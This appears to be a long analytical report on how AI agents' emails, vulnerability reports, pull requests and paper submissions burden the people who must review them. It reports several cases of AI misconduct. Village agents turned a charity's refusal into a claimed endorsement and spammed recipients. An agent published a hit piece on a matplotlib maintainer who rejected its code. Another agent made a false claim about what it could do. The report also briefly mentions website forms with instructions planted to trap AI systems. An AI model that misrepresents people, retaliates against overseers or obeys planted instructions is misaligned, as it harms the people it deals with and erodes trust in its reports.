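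Binksmith answered that Sage wanted to learn how well agents can do real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, and that agents need to interact with the world to do them. He accepted that Sage should probably have restricted the agents' emails when they began writing to charities. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* also argues for realistic tests, on the grounds that AI models have started to reach the top of most major benchmarks, which leaves open whether they can handle long, messy tasks. The Village has produced findings of this kind, such as the agents' distortion of Heifer's answer, which began with a refusal from a real charity.

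But a test can involve real people without surprising them. When Sage asked the agents to get a park cleaned in February 2026, 13 people signed up to help, according to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* If a human had also reviewed the emails before they were sent, Sage could still have seen whom the agents chose, how they found the addresses and what they made up. It would have missed only the reactions to emails that the reviewer stopped. Binksmith admitted that those reactions were more negative than he and his colleagues had predicted, but Sage learned this by letting the agents bother the recipients. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, a review for Sage, Tekofsky concedes that the spam could have been foreseen, though not how severe it would be.

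Review takes time too. Suppose judging an email and reading one each take a minute, and the reviewer approves ten emails in every hundred. Review then cuts the recipients' time from 100 minutes to ten, but takes 100 minutes of the reviewer's. The total rises to 110 minutes, but most of it now falls on the organisation that runs the agents, so it has a reason to make them write less. The reviewer can also remove a false endorsement that a recipient might need an hour to check.

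The Village's second charity fundraiser, in spring 2026, suggests that agents turn to other AI agents when they can't write to people freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), one of the agents, mentions in the blog post *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* that several of their requests to contact people were still awaiting review. The agents did most of their promotion among other AI agents, which they could contact without permission. On one blogging site for agents, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The fundraiser made $510, compared with about $2,000 the year before. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, mainly blames a smaller human audience, so the approval rule may have had little to do with the drop.

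Sage's rule is stricter than Willison's in one way, because it asks whether the recipient will benefit. Willison asks only for a human decision, so a sales manager could satisfy his rule by approving 10,000 agent-written emails that only the recipients spend time reading. Sage's rule would also exclude some messages that help the sender more than they burden the recipient, such as many interview requests.

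### Later emails from agents

In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails he had received from senders who described themselves as autonomous AI agents. One sender had been given 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, and listed the online checks that had hindered it. The other had surveyed the sign-up forms of several hundred websites and found that a few contained instructions meant to trap AI systems. A reader suggested that a person might be posing as an agent, and Schneier agreed this was possible.

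These emails offered more than the Village's thank-you emails did. They reported findings in Schneier's field, and the second linked to a write-up and the survey tool so that others could check its claims. One of his readers wished that agents would send them research emails too. But in the first email, Schneier had to read about 500 words of technical detail before he reached the words "No ask". He supposed that the models had learned from their training data that he was someone to write to about security problems. If so, other agents will probably write to him too.

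Some of these agents have no finding to report, or send more than one message. The blog AI Weirdness received six emails from one agent within a minute, and argues that anyone who lets an agent contact people unsupervised risks harassing them.

Damien Charlotin, another of Schneier's readers, made the best case against requiring human approval. He argued that agents should sometimes contact outsiders, for example to report wrongdoing or get legal advice. An agent that discovers fraud by its principal can't rely on the principal to approve an email reporting it. But the agent may be mistaken. The Village's agents turned a refusal into an endorsement with no sign that they meant to deceive, and an agent could just as easily misread an ordinary payment as a bribe. Charlotin has set up a contact point for agents with legal questions, so an agent that uses it is at least writing to someone who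 has agreed to read its messages.

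## Vulnerability reports to curl, first false and then true

curl is a free program, and a library of code for other programs, that transfers data over the internet. The people who look after it have to read what agents send them, because any of it might describe a way to attack a large share of the world's devices. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project 30 years ago and still leads it, estimates in *The pressure* (2026) that there are perhaps 30 billion copies of curl, in phones, cars, televisions and kitchen equipment.

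curl is open source, so anyone may read its code and look for vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could exploit. AI has made it almost free to write a report claiming to have found one. In 2025 more than 95% of those claims were wrong. Since March 2026 most reports have pointed to a real problem of some kind, and the curl team has been busier than ever.

### What a report asks of the team

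In September 2025, curl's security team consisted of seven maintainers, the people who run an open-source project and decide which outside contributions it accepts. The team received three or four reports a week. According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), someone usually answered within an hour. Several members then ran any example code and questioned the reporter to find out whether the claim was true, which took from a few hours to several days.

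A real vulnerability took more work. The team agreed on how severe it was, wrote a fix, traced which versions of curl contained the flaw and published an advisory. They also gave the flaw a CVE number, its identifier in an international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. About a week before the fix came out, they warned the makers of open-source operating systems.

In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting real vulnerabilities. HackerOne hosted it, and the Internet Bug Bounty programme funded the rewards. These ranged from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026). In almost seven years, reporters earned over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

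A false report earned the reporter nothing, but it also cost them nothing. Suppose a report has a 5% chance of earning $500, so it is worth $25 on average to the sender. That is too little to justify a week studying curl's code, but it is a good return on a few cents' worth of AI. If the team needs four hours to check the report, at $30 an hour, the check costs $120.

### Reports of flaws that did not exist

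The confirmation rate is the share of reports that describe a real problem of the kind claimed. When Stenberg announced the end of the bounty, he wrote that curl's confirmation rate had been above 15% for years but fell below 5% in 2025.

One report from May 2025 claimed a new way to attack curl through HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that web browsers use. It included example code and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program while it runs. The supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was invented. Brockmeier heard Stenberg tell a conference audience that he had wasted far too much time on the report. Asking such reporters questions didn't help, because they tended to reply with a chatbot's apology.

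Stenberg tried making reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Anyone he banned could open a new account the next day. Shaming people in public worked a little. On 31 January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports, to remove the incentive for making them up.

Bounties were probably part of the problem but can't explain all of it. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Somebody at Stenberg's talk came from a project that had seen a 600% increase without ever offering a bounty. Stenberg also suspected that researchers had found curl's easier flaws in the first five years, which would have lowered the confirmation rate even without AI.

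When curl ended its bounty, it also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, so the substantial drop in reports that followed doesn't show what effect ending the bounty had. Stenberg wondered whether some reporters hadn't found the new address yet. GitHub's system didn't suit the team, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a bounty. Within weeks it was getting more reports than ever.

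### More work from better reports

These reports were much better. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and that 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities. He wrote in *ignore the slop* (October 2026) that AI had still been involved in every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months.

A higher confirmation rate makes each real flaw cheaper to find. If a report takes h hours to check, the checking for each confirmed vulnerability takes

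h / 0.05 = 20h hours at a rate of 5%, and

h / 0.155 ≈ 6.5h hours at a rate of 15.5%.

But if twice as many reports arrive and the share that are real triples, there are also about six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. Suppose checking a report takes four hours, and fixing and publishing a real vulnerability takes another eight. The table compares 100 reports in 2025 with the 200 that would have arrived over the same length of time in spring 2026.

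| | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 5 | 31 |
| Hours spent checking | 400 | 800 |
| Hours spent fixing and publishing | 40 | 248 |
| Total hours | 440 | 1,048 |
| Checking hours per confirmed vulnerability | 80 | 26 |

The team wastes a much smaller share of its effort, but its total work more than doubles. The checking would double even if the fixes took no time.

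The true increase may be larger, because checking a good report can take longer. Stenberg makes this point in the slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), and adds that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. Once someone suspects that a function is invented, checking takes a minute. If a report describes the code correctly, the team has to work out whether an attacker could exploit what it describes. On the other hand, AI now often supplies code that demonstrates the problem, which used to be difficult for reporters to produce.

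The length of the reports also adds to the work. Stenberg complains that every report is hundreds of lines long and often repetitive. He would like reporters to write a short first paragraph and attach the rest. curl's disclosure policy now asks people to explain problems briefly in their own words and not to paste long AI-generated explanations.

Many reports that don't describe a vulnerability are still useful. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) writes that about 43% of reports described an ordinary bug for most of 2026. Of 200 reports, then, roughly 31 would identify a vulnerability, 86 a bug and 83 neither. But the team puts security reports ahead of nearly everything else, so it has to treat an ordinary bug as urgent when a reporter calls it a vulnerability.

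By late May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg spent almost all his working days on them, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. He acknowledged that the team could ignore the reports, but its members felt responsible for software they had helped put on so many devices.

In the earlier example of the blocked drain, the council that read the report also avoided paying for flood damage. A true report to curl may be worth far more, but most of the benefit goes to the people and companies that use curl. The curl team gets a little of it, because some members sell support contracts that depend on curl's reputation. A report can therefore have a net benefit overall and still leave the people who handle it worse off.

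### A month without reports

In June, Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts. He wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. One person emailed him a report anyway, and he ignored it.

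The risk was that somebody would find a serious flaw in July and have nobody to tell, while attackers might find it too. For minor flaws the delay matters less than it seems, because users already wait for curl's next release, which normally comes every eight weeks. For a serious flaw the team would bring the release forward, so a month's delay could do real damage. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, counted two high-severity flaws since 2021 and announced a third. Three in nearly six years is about a 4% chance of one in any month, although AI tools have probably raised it.

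July passed without an emergency. Stenberg doesn't know whether attackers gained anything from the pause, but says he would be surprised if they had. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, copied the idea and paused its security work for almost three weeks from 17 September. It had no emergency either, according to Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*. With a monthly risk of 4%, we would expect both pauses to pass without an emergency, so they are little evidence of how bad an emergency during a pause could be.

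curl's third high-severity flaw gives some idea. An attacker could use it to run code on someone else's device, though Stenberg's newsletter of 16 October 2026 says this would take a long series of bad luck. Anthropic found the flaw, and curl released a new version weeks early to fix it. If Anthropic had found it at the start of July, the team would not have heard about it for another month.

Stenberg had also feared a flood of reports when the month ended. According to his August newsletters, the first report arrived 30 minutes after curl reopened, but only seven came in the first week, and one of them described a real vulnerability. Few people seem to have been saving up their findings.

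### Handling minor flaws in public

After the quiet period, the release on 14 October fixed 24 vulnerabilities, a record for curl. A few days later, about ten new reports were arriving each day, and Stenberg spent most of that week sorting through them, he wrote in his newsletter of 24 October 2026.

Since 26 October curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities on its public GitHub page, keeping only more serious reports private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) doesn't expect this to reduce the work on each report, but he hopes more people will share it. He accepts that attackers will get slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. curl already put fixes for such flaws in its public code before each release, without mentioning that they concerned security. Now attackers also get an explanation of the flaw, and they can learn of it before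 a fix exists.

Stenberg and his colleagues had considered dismissing low-severity reports. CVE rules prevent this, because if curl refuses to assign a number to a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and get one from somebody else. Stenberg can still reject reports of flaws that would hurt no one, and he intends to do so more often. Many of the new reports depend on combinations of settings that no real program is likely to use.

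The public reports have attracted volunteers who pick up bugs and send in fixes, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 21 November 2026. He was pleased, but he had to spend more of his own time reviewing their work. In October, curl had already limited each contributor to two open pull requests (proposed code changes) at a time.

### Whether curl is typical

HackerOne's comparison showed that curl was unusual in 2025, but by April 2026 it no longer was. Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other projects were seeing a rise in good AI-assisted reports, and people from 27 projects said yes, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python. He called the poll unscientific, and people with the problem were more likely to answer. Still, one of the 27 was Ruby, whose reports had not risen meaningfully in HackerOne's figures. This suggests that the increase reached curl before other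 projects.

Other open-source projects have also received more reports. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and that some were now getting hundreds at once (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). In November, *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) described researchers using GitHub's private reporting at record scale. According to the blog post *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, the Linux kernel, like curl, has opened its reporting channel to the public so that people can see what others have already reported.

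curl is probably better placed than most projects to cope. Stenberg works on it full time and has a team, whereas he told his conference audience that the median open-source project has one maintainer.

### Who could pay for the work

People often suggest charging reporters a small fee. Stenberg objects that taking payments from many countries is complicated, that refunds and disputed charges would create more work, and that a fee would put off some people who had found real flaws. He hasn't ruled it out for good. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, reports that he has also resisted requiring a deposit.

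One of Brockmeier's readers proposed a fee of $10 per report, with $20 back if the flaw is real. A reporter would then make money only if more than half of their reports were right. At a confirmation rate of 15.5%, the average reporter would lose $6.90 per report, so the fee might deter many of the people who now report real flaws without pay. If curl had instead added a $10 fee to its old bounty, even careless reporters would have kept paying it, because a 5% chance of $500 is worth $25.

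A refundable deposit addresses false reports, which were curl's problem in 2025. People who report real vulnerabilities would get their deposits back, and the team would still have six times as many flaws to fix. Curl could keep the deposits to pay for the fixes, but it would then be charging people for helping its users, and some of them would publish the flaw instead or tell nobody.

Companies that use curl have a better reason to pay, because they benefit from the fixes. Stenberg has asked more of them to buy support contracts so that curl can pay more developers, but companies get the fixes whether they pay or not. The July pause gave them an extra reason to buy a contract, since paying customers kept their support, but no new customers signed up. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried, though two weeks' notice also gave large companies very little time to approve a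 contract.

curl may do better by selling something that other users don't get. Paying customers can buy older versions of curl with the latest security fixes added. Stenberg's newsletter of 9 October 2026 mentions slightly more interest in these as the number of vulnerabilities has grown. The drawback is that the team then has to fix the same flaw in several versions. The October release alone required 55 extra patches.

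### Checking before reporting

The finder has the most control over how much time review takes, because the finder decides what to send. Stenberg's October slides quote an example from the company Contrast Security of an AI scan of a large business application that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them took $128,000 worth of staff time, or about $400 for every dollar spent on scanning. A company that scans its own software pays for both the scan and the review, but when a stranger scans an open-source project and sends in every finding, the maintainers have to do the review.

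curl had a mild version of this experience in November, after it signed up for Anthropic's free scanning service for important open-source projects. An automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities. The team decided that five of them (11%) were real, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs at all. The last one had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Part of the reason for the low rate is that curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

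Stenberg thought the findings were good but were labelled vulnerabilities far too readily. Anthropic had attached demonstrations and in many cases a suggested fix, but more often than not somebody still had to study a long report and write the fix themselves. At four hours each, checking all 45 findings would take one person more than a month. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed two weeks later. According to Stenberg's newsletter of 5 December 2026, Anthropic sent 25 more findings in early December, and the team put them off until after its next release. He has suggested that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

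He is much happier with Aisle, a company whose engineers also search curl's code with AI. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), he credits it with 35 published vulnerabilities, more than anyone else has found, and praises the skilled people who back up its findings. Aisle's staff have also written dozens of changes to curl's code. Even so, most of what he called an "extensive queue" of reports in early September came from Aisle.

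GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tested more thorough checking in a pilot called Codename MDASH. The pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six open-source projects, according to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026). According to a Taiwanese news article, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. The maintainers heard about a problem only after seven Microsoft researchers had confirmed by hand that it was real and worked out how to fix it.

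The manual checks took about two days per project on average. That is about an hour per report if one researcher did the work, or nearly seven hours if all seven worked both days. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that reports with checked suggestions were much more efficient. At that speed, maintainers would have needed 1,000 to 2,000 hours to read 2,000 raw findings.

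By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 problems and released 14 of the fixes. These figures come from the companies that ran the pilot, and Microsoft announced a new version of its security model at the same time. All six projects had also received money from a GitHub security fund, so they may have had more time for fixes than most, yet 44 problems remained unfixed. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended entirely on maintainers' time.

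## Pull requests to open-source projects

People use agents to write fixes and other changes as well as to report bugs, and they send these changes to open-source projects as pull requests. Although a pull request seems more helpful than a bug report because the work appears to be finished, maintainers still have to decide whether to merge it into the project's code. That can take them longer than the agent took to write it.

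On GitHub, a contributor copies the project, edits the copy and submits the changes with a description of what they do. The project's tests usually run automatically. A maintainer then reads the changed lines, asks questions and may ask for revisions. The review continues until the maintainer merges the changes or closes the request.

### Why a correct change can be expensive

If the tests pass, the change probably hasn't broken anything that the tests cover. The maintainers still have to work out whether it does what the description claims, how it behaves in cases nobody tested, and whether it fits how the rest of the project works. The contributor may never come back after the merge, so the maintainers will also have to fix the new code's bugs and answer users' questions about it.

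Suppose an agent spends a dollar's worth of computing on a new feature for a small program, and the code is correct. A maintainer takes two hours to review it and then spends three hours a year looking after it. Over five years that comes to 17 hours, or $510 at $30 an hour. She should accept the feature if it saves 200 people an hour each, but she should decline even correct code if only four people want it.

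Agents have also made finished code less valuable to the project. A pull request for a feature that would have taken a programmer a week used to save the maintainers that week of work. Now they could get the same code from an agent for about a dollar. A contributor can still help by noticing a problem the maintainers had missed, testing the change on a machine they don't own, or understanding the code well enough to maintain it. But if the contributor has only passed on an agent's output, the maintainers might do better to start again themselves. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a complaint from a programmers' blog that rejecting such changes "takes more time than just writing the code".

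### What reviewers want to see

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, call a pull request reviewable if it has a manageable scope and comes with enough explanation, evidence and human involvement for a reviewer to use their time well. A correct change can fail this test if nobody explains why it is needed, while an unfinished one can pass if its author is clear about what is missing. When the author leaves out the explanation or the testing, the reviewer has to do that work, which the paper calls reviewability debt.

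The survey covered 239 practitioners in 31 countries, recruited through projects that had received pull requests from agents, other established projects and LinkedIn. About 78% had reviewed at least ten pull requests that they believed AI had largely written. Respondents rated how likely they were to accept each of eight kinds of change without further explanation, assuming the tests had passed. They rated each kind once for changes written by people and once for changes written by AI. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for six of the eight kinds.

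| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minor cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Extra tests | 80% | 62% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52% | 20% |
| Making code faster | 23% | 12% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The difference in review effort between agent-written and human-written code is largest when the code has been reorganised. Tests rarely cover everything a program does, so a reviewer relies partly on the author's assurance that nothing else has changed, and an author who hasn't read the code can't give that assurance. The difference is small for security-sensitive code, because hardly any reviewer would accept it unexplained from a person either.

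The gaps probably overstate how much AI authorship matters. Respondents always rated the human version first, which encouraged them to contrast the two, and the question about AI emphasized human explanation more. The survey also records what people say they would do, which may differ from what they do when they are short of time.

Still, most respondents had adopted some extra requirement for AI-written changes, and only 19% applied the same criteria whoever the author was. Two-thirds wanted the tests to pass before they looked, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason for putting off a review, which 65% chose, was a vague or generic AI-written description.

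### What the repositories show

Afroz and colleagues used activity in 294 popular projects from 2023 and 2024 to forecast 2025, then compared the forecast with what happened. The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than forecast, or about 520 more a week in total. The share that maintainers merged was only 1.06% lower than forecast. But for one-time contributors, who sent a project exactly one pull request, the merge rate was 18.18% lower than forecast, a difference of about nine percentage points, from roughly half to roughly 40%.

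Afroz and colleagues could not tell who had used AI, so other changes in 2025 may explain part of the difference. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024 and found no such effect on pull requests.

One-time contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 additional pull requests a week, and people who had sent more than one sent the rest. A project could therefore turn away everyone who contributes only once and still receive nearly all of the extra pull requests. Some of the repeat contributors may still be strangers to the project, since a newcomer who sends a dozen careless changes in one weekend is not a one-time contributor.

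Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", "AI spam" or something similar. They found 1,786, almost all from the year to July 2026. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and then levelled off. Maintainers merged fewer than 1% of them, as expected for pull requests marked this way.

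The median flagged change touched two files, the same as in a large study from before AI coding tools, so maintainers can't pick out these changes by their size. Half of the rejected requests were closed within about six hours after they were opened, but nobody measured how much of that time maintainers spent reading them.

Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any flagged pull requests, and two of those projects received 42% of the total. The problem looks much worse in the Linux Foundation's survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that respondents estimated about a quarter of incoming pull requests were low-quality or AI-generated, rising to nearly a third in projects with more than 50 contributors. Maintainers of those larger projects now worry more about burnout than about code quality.

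The two results are less contradictory than they look. Raskin and colleagues counted only cases where a maintainer had written one of their search terms, and they describe their figure as a lower bound. The Linux Foundation relied on estimates from people who chose to answer, and people with a bad queue have more reason to answer. The true share for a typical popular project is probably between the two figures, which is a very wide range.

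There is less evidence that each review takes longer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 conversations about specific pieces of code in 300 projects. Conversations in which a person reviewed an agent's code had 11.8% more comments than those in which a person reviewed another person's code, an average of roughly two instead of 1.76. But this count includes the agent's own replies, so the reviewers may not have written any more than usual. The figure is also based on just 6,519 of the conversations.

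Some of those replies do waste time. In one 16-turn exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to split its change in two. The agent offered to create a second pull request, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent said it could not create one.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, a 2026 paper on how people review agents' code, reports that 84% of the agents' pull requests in its sample had either no recorded review or reviews only from other agents. Maintainers may have read some of these pull requests without commenting.

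### Who pays under each rule

Most popular projects have no written rules about AI. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found policies in 118 of 1,000 highly popular GitHub projects. Of those 118 projects, 78% allow contributors to use AI and 22% discourage it; 51% require contributors to disclose AI use, and 74% require a person to oversee the work.

A disclosure rule burdens honest contributors the most. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that contributors who admit to using AI will face more questions about the same code, which they may avoid by keeping quiet. Contributors disclosed AI use from the start in 14% of the pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' sample, and in under 2% more after a maintainer asked. curl had the same problem with its vulnerability reports. Disclosure can still help a reviewer decide where to look, but it doesn't reduce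 the amount of reading. Some projects don't want disclosure at all. The policy of goose, itself an AI agent, says it would be odd if contributors had not used one.

Bans shift the burden to people who use AI carefully, and to users who would have benefited from their work. Immich, a program for storing photos, asks people not to send AI-generated pull requests because they tend to need so much back-and-forth. That is a reasonable way to save time if maintainers can recognise AI-written code quickly, but they often have to guess. In 117 of the flagged cases, the only reason a maintainer gave was that the change looked like AI. Only 4% of flagged authors objected, which suggests that most of these guesses were right, or that wrongly accused authors didn't think it was worth arguing.

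A project can also close itself to outsiders, and GitHub now lets projects turn off pull requests. This immediately saves maintainers the most work. But outsiders who have fixed a bug for themselves then have to reapply the fix to each new version, and everyone else keeps the bug. Afroz and colleagues warn of a "rigidity trap", in which a closed project looks healthy for years while it runs out of people to replace its maintainers.

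Under a vouching system, a project considers a newcomer's work only after an existing member vouches for them. Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, uses this system. Members have to spend time getting to know people, and newcomers without contacts may never have their work considered. When Afroz and colleagues asked 229 practitioners which remedies they would adopt, 39% were likely to require verified identity or an endorsement. Stricter automated tests (73%) and closing obviously suspect changes without review (71%) were much more popular, and both take maintainers very little effort.

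Maintainers can also use AI to help vet contributions, and three in four of those in the Linux Foundation's survey already do. But somebody also has to read the AI reviewer's comments. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 17% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 57% of those from people.

### GitHub's cap on open pull requests

In June 2026 GitHub began letting projects limit how many pull requests each person without permission to edit the project's code can have open at once. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, requests from a person's agent count towards the limit, drafts do not, and maintainers can exempt people they trust.

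The cap makes contributors choose which of their changes most deserves a review. They can often do this better than the maintainers, but previously had no reason to. GitHub quotes a maintainer of AutoGPT, an agent project, who says the cap has made the team want to review pull requests again. The cap also holds back productive contributors who aren't on the exempt list. If the limit is two and reviews take four weeks, even an excellent contributor can have only 26 changes reviewed a year.

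A limit on pull requests per person does little when many people send one each, as happened at click, a Python library in Raskin and colleagues' sample. There, 256 people sent 291 flagged pull requests, and a lifetime limit of one per person would have stopped only 35 of them. At transformers, a library for running AI models, the same limit would have stopped 156 of 454. A limit per person suits a project like Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, whose maintainer describes enthusiastic users sending many pull requests that need nearly identical reviews.

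The cap also applies to each project separately, so someone can stay within every limit while sending changes to hundreds of projects. Only GitHub can see this, and it says it is exploring ways to catch such people. Afroz and colleagues think platforms owe maintainers this help because platforms publicly count each user's contributions, which gives people a reason to send more. Some programmers send changes mainly to improve a profile that employers will see. GitHub could reduce that incentive without any work from maintainers.

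### What honest newcomers pay

Several of these rules depend more on who sent the pull request than on the code. One objection is that honest newcomers then suffer for other people's carelessness, because they have no reputation to counter suspicion. The Transformers project, for example, has closed a pull request because it doesn't allow first-time contributors to use AI. A bot there also flags new accounts.

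Newcomers matter to a project mainly because some of them stay. Suppose it takes three hours to help a newcomer through a first pull request, and one newcomer in 20 becomes a regular contributor. The project then spends 60 hours of help for each new regular. If agents send half of the pull requests that seem to come from newcomers, and maintainers can't tell which half, the total rises to 120 hours. At some point maintainers will stop helping, and the people who wanted to learn will lose the most.

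Among respondents who told Rahman and colleagues how their communication had changed, more than a quarter said they were blunter or taught less when AI had written the code. One mentor told a mailing list that reviewing now felt like "free work for robots", according to Afroz and colleagues. Projects often label easy tasks as "good first issues" to attract beginners. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) shows that the merge rate for newcomers' work on these tasks fell from 62% to 42%, although the evidence linking the fall to AI is only anecdotal.

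Reviewers can, however, judge newcomers by their conduct rather than their reputations, and most of Rahman and colleagues' respondents said they would. 82% gave much weight to a professional response to the first round of feedback, while only 23% gave much weight to an active GitHub profile. Faced with a newcomer's pull request that looked like careless AI output, 56% would ask the newcomer to show that they understood it, and 13% would close it if nobody seemed to have edited the output. A sincere beginner can meet these demands in a few minutes, without knowing anyone on the project.

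Such tests may not keep agents out. Rahman and colleagues argue that it is hard to respond well to feedback without understanding the change, but agents reply promptly and politely for as long as anyone keeps asking. Some projects require a screenshot to prove that the contributor tried the change, but one mentor has received AI-generated screenshots of an interface that did not exist. The objection seems right about vouching and account age, which can shut out a newcomer whatever she does. Asking for an explanation is fairer, but maintainers have to read the answer, which an agent may also have written.

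### When an agent objects to a refusal

A dispute in February 2026 showed that rejecting a pull request can also burden a maintainer. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. He closed a pull request, meant to speed up some of the library's code, from an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The project had reserved this easy task for newcomers, and it required a person who understood the code to take responsibility for each contribution.

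According to Shambaugh's blog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent then researched him and his past work and published an article attacking him by name. The article accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, and claimed that he had rejected the code because he felt threatened. He did not know who was running the agent. The agent later published an apology.

Closing the pull request was routine, but Shambaugh then had to read the agent's article, answer it in public and explain to other people what had happened. He also worried that a future employer's AI system might find the article and treat it as true. A person whose code he had rejected could have written the same things, but would have spent an evening on it and risked their own reputation. Whoever ran the agent stayed anonymous and so risked very little.

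This is a single case, and most refusals end quietly, but it gives maintainers another reason to say as little as possible when they reject a pull request. Many already don't explain their refusals. Maintainers gave no reason in 439 of the cases that Raskin and colleagues examined, and 339 of those were at transformers and click, the two projects with the most flagged pull requests. The volume of pull requests probably explains this better than fear of retaliation does. Either way, if a maintainer mistakes a beginner's own work for an agent's, the beginner may never find out what was wrong with it.

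## Papers submitted to journals and conferences

Journals and conferences depend on researchers, usually unpaid, to review the papers they receive. An editor first decides whether to send a paper out for review. Rejecting it at this stage is called a desk rejection. Otherwise, the editor invites other researchers in the field to review it. If two reviewers spend six hours each on a paper, their time is worth $360 at $30 an hour. If the journal then rejects the paper, the author can send it to another journal, which has to find two more reviewers.

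### More papers and fewer willing reviewers

The publisher Elsevier received about 3.5 million papers in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, according to *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026). Submissions to Springer Nature, another publisher, grew more than 30% to 3.1 million. Submissions to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, rose 14.3%, from 248,823 to 284,486.

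arXiv grew much faster in 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the number of submissions each September as 9,869 in 2016, 20,569 in 2024 and 40,363 in 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators.

Among journals that use ScholarOne, submissions grew fastest at the small ones. Dahl (2026), who manages the system, reports in *Is Growth Always Good News?* that submissions rose by 33% overall between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. They rose by 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 papers in the earlier quarter, and by 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. Some of this gap may be an artefact, because a journal that happened to have a quiet quarter in 2025 was likely to have a busier one a year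 later. But small journals often have part-time editors and little administrative help, so any increase is hard for them to handle.

Editors also find it harder to recruit reviewers. Researchers accepted 43% of ScholarOne's review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). Over roughly the same period, the number of invitations more than doubled and the pool of reviewers grew by 54%. The extra invitations roughly offset the lower acceptance rate, so the total number of reviews that researchers agreed to do probably didn't fall, but the average person in the pool agreed to about a third fewer.

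Editors lose time to the extra refusals. Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne, calculates that for every 100 invitations, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer. That is about 18 days for each reviewer they secure, though some of the waits overlap.

### What AI explains

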